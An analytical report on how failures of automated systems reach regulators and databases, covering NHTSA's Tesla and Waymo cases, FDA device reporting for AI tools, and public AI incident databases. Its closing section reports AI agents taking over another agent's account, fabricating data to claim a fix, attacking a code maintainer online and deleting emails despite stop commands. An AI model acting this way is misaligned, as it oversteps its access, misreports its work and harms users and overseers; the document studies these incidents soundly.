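NHTSA learned of traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system mostly from Tesla owners. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of these violations, mainly cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, only 14 of them crashes. Owners reported 44 of the incidents, 11 came from mandatory reports, and NHTSA listed press articles for the other three. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem there.

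A Waymo car has no driver who could report its faults. Waymo's school bus problem began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo filed with NHTSA. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, some cars that were stopping for a school bus determined that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were flashing.

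The Waymo case fits the definition of a systemic alignment failure better than the Autopilot case. Waymo wanted its cars to keep out of the way of buses and to wait for children, but after the update the first aim sometimes overrode the second. Every car with the update had the same fault.

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near students who were getting off, and the press reported it. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists that press report as the only evidence, with no complaints or crashes. NHTSA still judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week.

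Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in illegal school bus passing, and the company updated all its cars between November 5 and 17. It agreed to a recall in early December but declined Texas officials' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

School districts had the best outside evidence. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing illegally, and Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents with Waymo cars by late January 2026. Under-reporting is much less of a problem with cameras because no passer-by has to recognize a failure and decide to report it. But the cameras can't capture kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to film.

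NHTSA's opening documents, together with its petition file NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), show how differently these patterns reached it:

| Pattern | NHTSA opened a case | What brought it to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot hits parked emergency vehicles | August 2021 | Crashes known mostly before mandatory reporting |
| FSD crashes in poor visibility | October 2024 | Mandatory reports |
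| FSD commits traffic violations | October 2025 | Mostly owner complaints |
| Waymo cars pass school buses | October 2025 | One press report |
| Tesla robotaxis speed in school zones (alleged) | October 2026 | A petition with three videos |

Mandatory reporting was fast when there was a collision. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). In July, NHTSA's head told self-driving car companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it would not trigger a mandatory report.

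### How a software recall resembles a model update

Owners of GM cars had to take them to a dealer for a new switch. Waymo owns its cars and repaired all 3,067 of them remotely, finishing about two weeks before its safety board decided to classify the repair as a recall. An AI developer can replace a faulty model for all its users in much the same way.

A fast fix can still be incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new review of 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school bus incidents it had identified occurred after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March.

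Incidents after an update may have a different cause from those before it. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A database that recorded only "passed school bus" would group this incident with those from the autumn, although this one involved a human mistake and the others a software flaw.

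To judge an update, an analyst needs to know why the system acted as it did and which version was running. The Order lets companies keep this information from the public.

### Crash counts without miles

The mandatory reports give the number of crashes but not the miles driven with the system on, so NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from them alone. When it investigated traffic violations by Tesla's FSD, it had to ask the company for monthly mileage with the system on and off (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

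Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Teslas send crash data to the company automatically if they have a cellular connection and the antenna survives. Most rival makers of Level 2 systems learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims. Tesla will therefore tend to report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash equally often.

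The numbers below are invented, but they show how much this can matter:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 900 million | 50 million |
| Crashes that happened | 100 | 50 |
| Share the maker learns of | 90% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 10 |
| Miles per reported crash | 10 million | 5 million |
| Miles per actual crash | 9 million | 1 million |

Maker A files nine times as many crash reports as Maker B, although its cars travel nine times as far between crashes. Adjusting for mileage shows that B is worse, but it looks only twice as bad as A, rather than nine times, because most of B's crashes are missing from the reports.

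NHTSA would not fully solve this by using disproportionality to compare the mix of crashes that each maker reports. Tesla mostly receives data when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to police in 2021. Types of crash that tend to set off airbags would therefore make up too large a share of Tesla's reports, whether or not Autopilot was worse at avoiding them.

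NHTSA based its Autopilot findings on individual crashes rather than crash rates. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data on timing, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact. That is good evidence that drivers were not paying attention, and it does not depend on mileage data. However, it does not show whether a car on Autopilot crashes more often than a car without it.

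### Late and incomplete reports

Automatic data collection does not guarantee prompt reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 Tesla reports that might be late. The agency had received many reports several months or more after the crash, although the rules then required them within one or five days of Tesla learning of it. NHTSA asked about computer outages and faulty communication modules in the cars. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered.

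A company can also report on time but omit the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled toward the side of the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The initial impact might have been hard for any driver to avoid, but the robotaxi pulled over because of software that every Cruise robotaxi shared. Cruise recalled its fleet in November 2023 to change that software, and the following year it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

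Analysts who had only the first reports would have attributed the crash to a human driver's mistake. To correct that, NHTSA needed the video or a company willing to describe it fully, because more reports of the same quality would not have helped.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known Autopilot lawsuit arose from a crash in Florida on April 25, 2019. George McGee, whose Model S was on Autopilot, bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report that relays coverage from the US site Electrek. Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys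 general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

The verdict came 20 months after the Autopilot recall and four years after NHTSA opened its investigation, so it did not reveal the pattern. NHTSA also had evidence from many more crashes. Its investigators had reviewed 446 of them in depth, using onboard video, crash recorders and data logs.

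The lawsuit revealed more about one crash and how Tesla handled the evidence. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it did not have some of the crash data, but their expert recovered it from the car's computer. A reporting body's files depend on what companies find in their own records. NHTSA can demand those records, but it may have no reason to doubt a company that says they don't exist. A plaintiff has a strong incentive to check and can spend several years studying one car.

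The jury also gave Tesla a financial reason to change its product, which a request for information does not do. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes another death, in New Jersey, where Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on.

### The five dates for Autopilot and the school buses

NHTSA made both patterns public before a lawsuit did, though mandatory reports were not the first sign of either. The second date for Autopilot is a range because the crashes accumulated gradually. Four of the crashes on NHTSA's list had happened by January 2020.

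| Date | Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|
| First known event | January 2018 | September 22, 2025 |
| Enough reports held | Between January 2020 and July 2021 | By October 17, 2025, with one press report and Waymo's mileage |
| The body acts | Investigation in August 2021; recall in December 2023 | Investigation on October 17, 2025; recall in December 2025 |
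| First lawsuit | By 2021 for Autopilot crashes in general, including Benavides | None known; Waymo reported no collisions from the fault |
| Pattern public through a lawsuit | August 2025 at the Benavides verdict, for inattentive drivers in general; NHTSA had made the pattern public in 2021 | None known |

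## AI medical devices: failures that the report form has no box for

If an AI model starts to read X-rays slightly less accurately than before, doctors and companies may not see anything they would recognise as an incident, as they would if a car hit a parked fire engine. US law treats many such models as medical devices. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The agency collects reports of their failures through a system it first built for physical products such as stents and hip implants.

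### Who must report a device failure

The FDA's database of device reports is called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The duty to report depends on who learns of the failure, as FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
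|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient center | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient center | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

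Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, and doctors' offices do not have to report anything, although both may do so voluntarily. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* describes a survey of about 250 US physicians. In it, 67% said they would probably tell the FDA about a harm from a drug or device, but only 49% expected the average doctor in their specialty to do so. The most common reasons for not reporting were not knowing how and not having time.

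Each report is labeled death, injury or malfunction. As with drug reports, the counts don't show how often a failure happens or what caused it.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the first systematic assessment of MAUDE's reports on AI devices. It matched 823 devices that the FDA authorized between 2010 and 2023 with only 943 reports. MAUDE received 5.1 million reports on all devices between 2015 and 2019 alone, and *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of them concerned products that were purely software.

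Two types of product account for 63% of the 943 reports. A system that identifies microbes in patient samples had 319 reports, mostly for naming the wrong microbe, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app had 275. The top four types account for 82%. The paper's table contradicts the claim in its text that more than 98% of reports came from fewer than five devices.

Babic and colleagues caution that these products may not be the worst, since their makers may report more diligently. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

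Many reports lacked basic facts, and more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% is probably too high, since the counts printed beside it give 65%. These gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant because a model's accuracy can depend on the patients, the setting and the person using it. Manufacturers could not always fill these gaps later. In one case, the glucose meter's maker wrote that the user had refused to help it troubleshoot.

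The labels were also unreliable. Both reports labelled as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, but neither attributed the death to the meter. A report labelled as an injury described a false negative on a heart scan, which the company traced to a human analyst's error. Some reports labelled as malfunctions described mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips.

### Errors that appear only across many patients

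Better-completed forms would still leave out some failures, because each form describes what happened to one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient is healthy, the model may still be working properly, since this should happen to one in five such patients. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the model.

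A model can also become less accurate without any change to its software. In *covariate shift*, the mix of patients changes, as when a hospital takes a model trained on younger men and uses it on older men. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes. A third problem is *instability*, in which the model gives very different results for two similar patients. Nobody can notice this without comparing them. MAUDE has no category for any of these problems because none of them is an adverse event.

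Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 clinics use the same model to read mammograms. Each clinic screens 1,000 women a year, six of whom have cancer. The model finds 80% of the cancers before the clinics install new scanners and 75% afterwards.

| | One clinic | All 100 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per year | 6 | 600 |
| Missed before the change | 1.2 | 120 |
| Missed after the change | 1.5 | 150 |

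The model now misses 30 more cancers a year, but each clinic has only about one extra miss every three years. A radiologist who hears of a missed tumor has no more reason to suspect the model than a doctor had to blame Vioxx for a single heart attack. If the manufacturer heard of the miss, it might have to file a report, but that report would look just like those for the 120 cancers the model was already missing each year.

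The change becomes visible only when someone compares detection rates. If there are n cancers in each year, the standard error of the difference between the two years' rates is

√[(0.80 × 0.20)/n + (0.75 × 0.25)/n].

Across all the clinics, n is 600 and the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so a fall of five points is just large enough to distinguish from chance. At a single clinic, n is 6 and the standard error is 24 points, so the fall would be undetectable. The analyst would also need to know which women had cancer, including those the model missed, and could perhaps get this from a cancer registry.

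An AI medical device that loses accuracy on a new scanner has an ordinary performance fault, not misalignment, but incident reports would miss a slight change in a chatbot's behavior in the same way.

### Recalls without matching reports

Recalls give a rough check on how many known faults MAUDE contains. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43, a median of 458 days after authorization. Only 14 of the 43 appeared in MAUDE. Another seven appeared only in safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 appeared in neither.

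MAUDE therefore had no matching report for about two-thirds of the recalled devices, although the researchers searched by name and may have missed some reports. Manufacturers recalled 27% of the 52 devices that did appear in MAUDE, compared with 3% of the other 851. But the study did not establish whether the reports came before the recalls, so it cannot show that they gave a warning.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, so companies do discover that their devices give wrong answers. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for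 devices with no reported clinical validation. The count excludes software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would miss a model that its manufacturer quietly corrected.

AI devices have lower rates of recalls and reported harms than comparable devices without AI, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They may be safer, or people may be less likely to notice when they fail.

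### Reports that the public could not see

For two decades the FDA kept millions of device reports out of MAUDE. Under its alternative summary reporting program, it granted 108 exemptions that let manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center at the time, defended the program in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* as a way to free staff to look for new dangers. A former official recalled that about 15 people had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical.

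But doctors who searched MAUDE didn't know what was missing. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, published in March 2019, describes a surgeon who saw a surgical stapler lock up during an operation. He searched MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler problems, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000.

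A separate exemption covered injuries that patients alleged in lawsuits. It let manufacturers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, combine many of these injuries into one public report and list them in a spreadsheet that only the FDA received. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries that lawyers had already gathered, but a researcher counting public reports would have seen only one.

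The FDA ended the alternative program in 2019 and released the old data, which contained 5.7 million incidents according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. The replacement program still accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but these appear in the public database and are not allowed to include deaths or serious injuries. Ren and colleagues found that 552 of their 903 AI devices were eligible for the replacement program. This could affect much of the evidence on AI devices, since 91% of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied were labelled as malfunctions.

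### Late reports

Manufacturers also send many reports after the deadline. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured the delays in more than 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The results appear in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*:

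| Time from the manufacturer learning of the event to the FDA receiving the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes reports with unusable dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could remove much of the delay by pursuing a few companies. The study covered all medical devices and did not measure delays in reports about AI separately.

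### Can the existing system be extended?

Babic and colleagues think MAUDE could cover some of the missing failures. They propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. Manufacturers would also test for instability and report how well the model works for different groups of patients. In the mammogram example, the FDA would at least know where to look if the manufacturer reported that the clinics had changed scanners. But these would be regular measurements rather than incident reports, and they also discuss replacing the present approach altogether.

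Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, argues for a narrower extension, with extra monitoring only for devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Ordinary safety processes are enough for the many AI devices that behave predictably or can do little harm. Coleman limits the extra monitoring because hospitals will not adopt it if it costs too much or burdens their staff. A cancer detector whose accuracy varied from one scanner to another would probably qualify for it.

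The FDA has also been merging its databases. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE that May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Guide* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that the old device data had moved to the new system. The change should make reports easier to search, but *Adverse Events Centralized* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) points out that it does not alter which device failures companies must report. Drift therefore still does not count as a reportable event.

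ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has added a way to report AI errors through the confidential problem reporting network it has run since 1972. Health workers can report wrong outputs and near misses as well as injuries. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers and regulators of hazards. Reports don't have to meet the FDA's severity threshold, but someone still has to suspect an error. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly quality or safety managers, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had.

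Finding the extra missed cancers would require what Shuren called active surveillance, in which software continually searches records of routine care for signs of trouble. The FDA has been working on a national system of this kind since 2012.

### The five dates for surgical staplers and TruDi

Incident reports cannot establish any of the first three dates for a gradual loss of accuracy like the one in the mammogram example, because the reports never show a pattern. The stapler case has better dates, although staplers are not AI devices.

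The closest AI case is TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. There were eight reports of malfunctions and injuries before its maker added AI and 100 afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, which summarises Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. Reuters could not verify their claims, and TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Reports may also have risen because surgeons were using TruDi more, which can't be checked without usage figures.

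| Date | Surgical staplers | TruDi |
|---|---|---|
| First known event | No later than 2001, in reports of deaths going back to 1994 | Cannot be given; nobody has shown that the AI caused an injury |
| Enough reports held | By 2004, when an FDA official wrote that the hidden database had received more than 5,100 reports in 28 months | Cannot be given; a count of 100 reports does not show when a signal appeared |
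| The body acts | 2019, with a safety review soon after the KFF Health News investigation | No action known |
| First lawsuit | Cannot be given; patients sued over operations in 2012 and 2013, but earlier suits are possible | Before the Reuters investigation; exact date not established |
| Pattern public through a lawsuit | None known; journalists published the hidden totals in March 2019 | None established; Reuters drew on both FDA reports and lawsuits |

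## Public AI incident databases: what a record built from news reports can show

The law requires manufacturers to report faulty glucose meters to the FDA. Most failures of chatbots and AI agents don't have to be reported, so the best-known public collections of AI failures rely on news reports. Volunteers and editors collect these reports for the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger, automated collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts AIID's entries into categories.

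### How the three databases work

Anyone can submit a story to AIID. Human editors then decide whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. If the event already has an entry, they add the story to it by hand. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of these contributors submit stories they happen to come across, so AIID's contents depend heavily on what they read.

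AIM compiles its records automatically, without contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar on file to determine whether to merge them. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the system will probably treat later coverage as a separate event.

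The MIT tracker relies on reports collected by AIID. Simon Mylius, who described the first version in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), used a language model to label each incident by type of risk and severity of harm. He told TIME that AIID's lack of structure made it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets". AIID hosts several classification schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to every entry. By the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), 214 incidents had labels under one scheme for classifying harm.

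The tracker's labels are only lightly tested. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best language model matched or beat the experts' agreement on all five classification schemes, but only after the researchers improved its instructions using the same ten incidents. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and in *How is AI harming us?* the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises readers to treat the tracker's trends as indicative.

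AIID has grown faster in 2026, judging by the roundups that Daniel Atherton writes for its blog, among them *AI Incident Roundup – August, September, and October 2025*:

| Period | New AIID entries |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

As of September 19, 2026, the newest entry on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, AIID's home page, was number 1697. The number indicates roughly when editors created the entry, not when the event happened or how many people it affected. For example, three days earlier, the editors had added a 2022 story about a Kansas police lieutenant who used license-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife.

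AIM is about eleven times as large. The OECD reported that it held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September, and the OECD's *AIM* home page listed about 18,935 in mid-November, or about 23 new entries a day.

### Which failures get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Most are stages at which any incident report can get lost, but a public database must also pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker tends to pass these filters, while harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't.

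An incident is also more likely to enter the database if it affects a prominent person. In February 2026, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for such agents, reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. AIID lists this as incident 1542. The same failure in an unknown person's inbox would have been much less likely to make the news.

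Editors' interests also shape the collection. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the country's local press for earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026) warns readers in *AI Incident Roundup – May, June, and July 2026* not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored, but it also made AI failures look unusually common in Kosovo.

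Many of the recorded incidents are cases of misuse. Of the same 148 entries, Atherton classed 27 as scams and impersonation and 25 as political influence operations. Only 11 fell under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and in at least five of those a person had used AI for an attack or tried to manipulate an AI system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems that generate images, video and voices now account for about half of reported incidents. Readers can therefore learn little about alignment from a count dominated by deepfakes.

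AIM's entries are more varied still. Among 17 dated November 9 or 10, 2026, one was about a forecast that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and another was about Norway's limits on new data centers. Only two clearly involved an AI system going beyond what its user or operator wanted. One was an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website in June. AIM dated the entry November 10 because the story was about Australia's plan for an AI regulator.

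The best comparison between the databases comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who searched both for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users in 2024 and 2025:

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 14 | 85 |
| Separate cases involving individuals | 8 | 4 |

AIM had six times as many matching entries as AIID but half as many individual cases. Most of its entries were duplicates or articles about the problem in general. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers applied a language model to AIID's entries and filtered AIM's by country and type of harm first. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that having more entries doesn't mean AIM covers more events.

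### One fault, how many incidents?

Editors can correct duplicates, but it is harder to decide whether a recurring failure, or one model that harms many people across many deployments, counts as one incident or many. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem.

AIID varies in how it groups cases into entries. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and the database has one entry for all of them. It has two entries for two Florida families whom scammers targeted with AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs. Both decisions are reasonable, since Discord's bans had a common cause and the dog scams had different victims in different towns. But the resulting total of three incidents does not measure how many faults occurred or how many people were affected.

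An analyst studying a systemic alignment failure would want to know at least how many separate faults exist and how many times each has occurred. AIID partly addresses this with its category of "variants", events that resemble an existing incident in their causes, harms and the system involved. But an editor has to know or guess an event's cause to classify it as a variant, and the cause is often missing from news stories.

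Software can already help with the simpler task of matching stories to events. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used 3,805 AIID reports about 815 incidents, training models on three quarters of the data and testing them on 475 reports. For each report, the software ranked existing incidents by similarity so that an editor could choose from the top of the list. Models that compared the meaning of whole texts did better than methods based on shared words. Including the description as well as the title raised ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points, and more training data also improved performance.

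This would save editors time, but finding a shared fault is a different problem. The software succeeds when it matches two stories about the same event. If two chatbots fail in the same way in different countries and under different brand names, it should treat the failures as two events. The lower-ranked suggestions might be more useful for connecting such failures, although Russo and colleagues did not test this.

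Mengesha and colleagues propose measuring harm relative to exposure instead of relying on the number of entries. The analyst first defines precisely who is at risk, what exposes them, what event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm, H, and the exposure, E, in two periods and compares H/E. The framework classes a problem as "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, and as "escalating" if both grow.

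In the main example, exposure means a conversation in which an American user seeks support about suicide or self-harm, and harm means a conversation of this kind in which the chatbot responds badly:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated exposure | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harm | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% |
| Harm recorded in AIID | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

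The number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, but the rate fell by almost half, so the framework classifies the result as "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, it gives that classification a 59% probability, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly in difficult test conversations, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. If those figures are wrong, or other companies' models improved less, the classification could change. Because the test conversations were chosen to be challenging, the estimate of 4 million bad responses may also be much too high.

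AIID provided only a minimum count. Nearly all of the increase from two to at least 10,014 came from two entries about general findings, one of them an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so the increase does not show a surge in harm. The framework could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't announce their attempts.

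### What the databases are for

The databases' operators don't claim to measure incident rates, so it would be unfair to criticise the databases for failing to do so. AIID's stated purpose is to index a collective history of harms and near harms, and its operators tell users to treat the contents as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents in the industry. The OECD calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor" and acknowledges that it probably covers only a subset of incidents. The OECD has also observed that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but this share measures news coverage, not how often incidents occur.

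Teachers have also used AIID to explain AI harms to students, and researchers have used it to study risks in health care, cybersecurity and hiring. Sidhu and colleagues argue that public databases put pressure on companies to monitor their products. An entry can preserve the details of an event after the company has changed the product and reporters have stopped covering it. A verified case, even an unrepresentative one, is enough to refute a claim that something never happens.

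Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, and 90% said that tracking changes in clearly defined kinds of incident was needed or greatly needed. The databases can supply examples and minimum counts for this work, but usage figures would have to come from companies or surveys.

### Transcripts that users post

Many people who catch an AI agent disobeying them post a screenshot instead of telling a journalist. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected such posts for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behavior such as ignoring instructions or hiding actions.

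The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or shock and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model discarded plainly irrelevant posts. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. They kept posts that scored at least 5, removed duplicates and excluded experiments.

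| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Passed the first filter | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The incidents include an agent that lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. Another agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a software bug and made up data to support the claim. In the only incident to score 8, a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's proposed code, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post that attacked him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for this.

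Few of the 698 incidents are as clear as that. Claude gave 516 of them, or 74%, the minimum score of 5, which means that the evidence was partial, the behavior minor or the post's credibility open to some doubt. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scoring on 52 posts and found that Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly more than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. This is good evidence that Claude scores posts much as an expert would, but a faked screenshot can fool an expert too. An agent that deletes the wrong files may also have misunderstood its instructions.

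The number of incidents grew 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in complaints doesn't explain the change. But during those five months companies released several agents that were more capable, and OpenClaw appeared in November. People may have been giving agents more work, or posting better evidence, while the models' tendency to disobey stayed the same. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents had performed, and only the companies could tell them.

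Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that AIID captured only a small fraction of these incidents, but they don't give a figure. AIID gained 466 entries on all kinds of AI harm in the 12 months to July 2026, so even if each had described a different one of the 698 incidents, about a third would be missing. When the study came out, AIM covered its nearly 700 cases in a single entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

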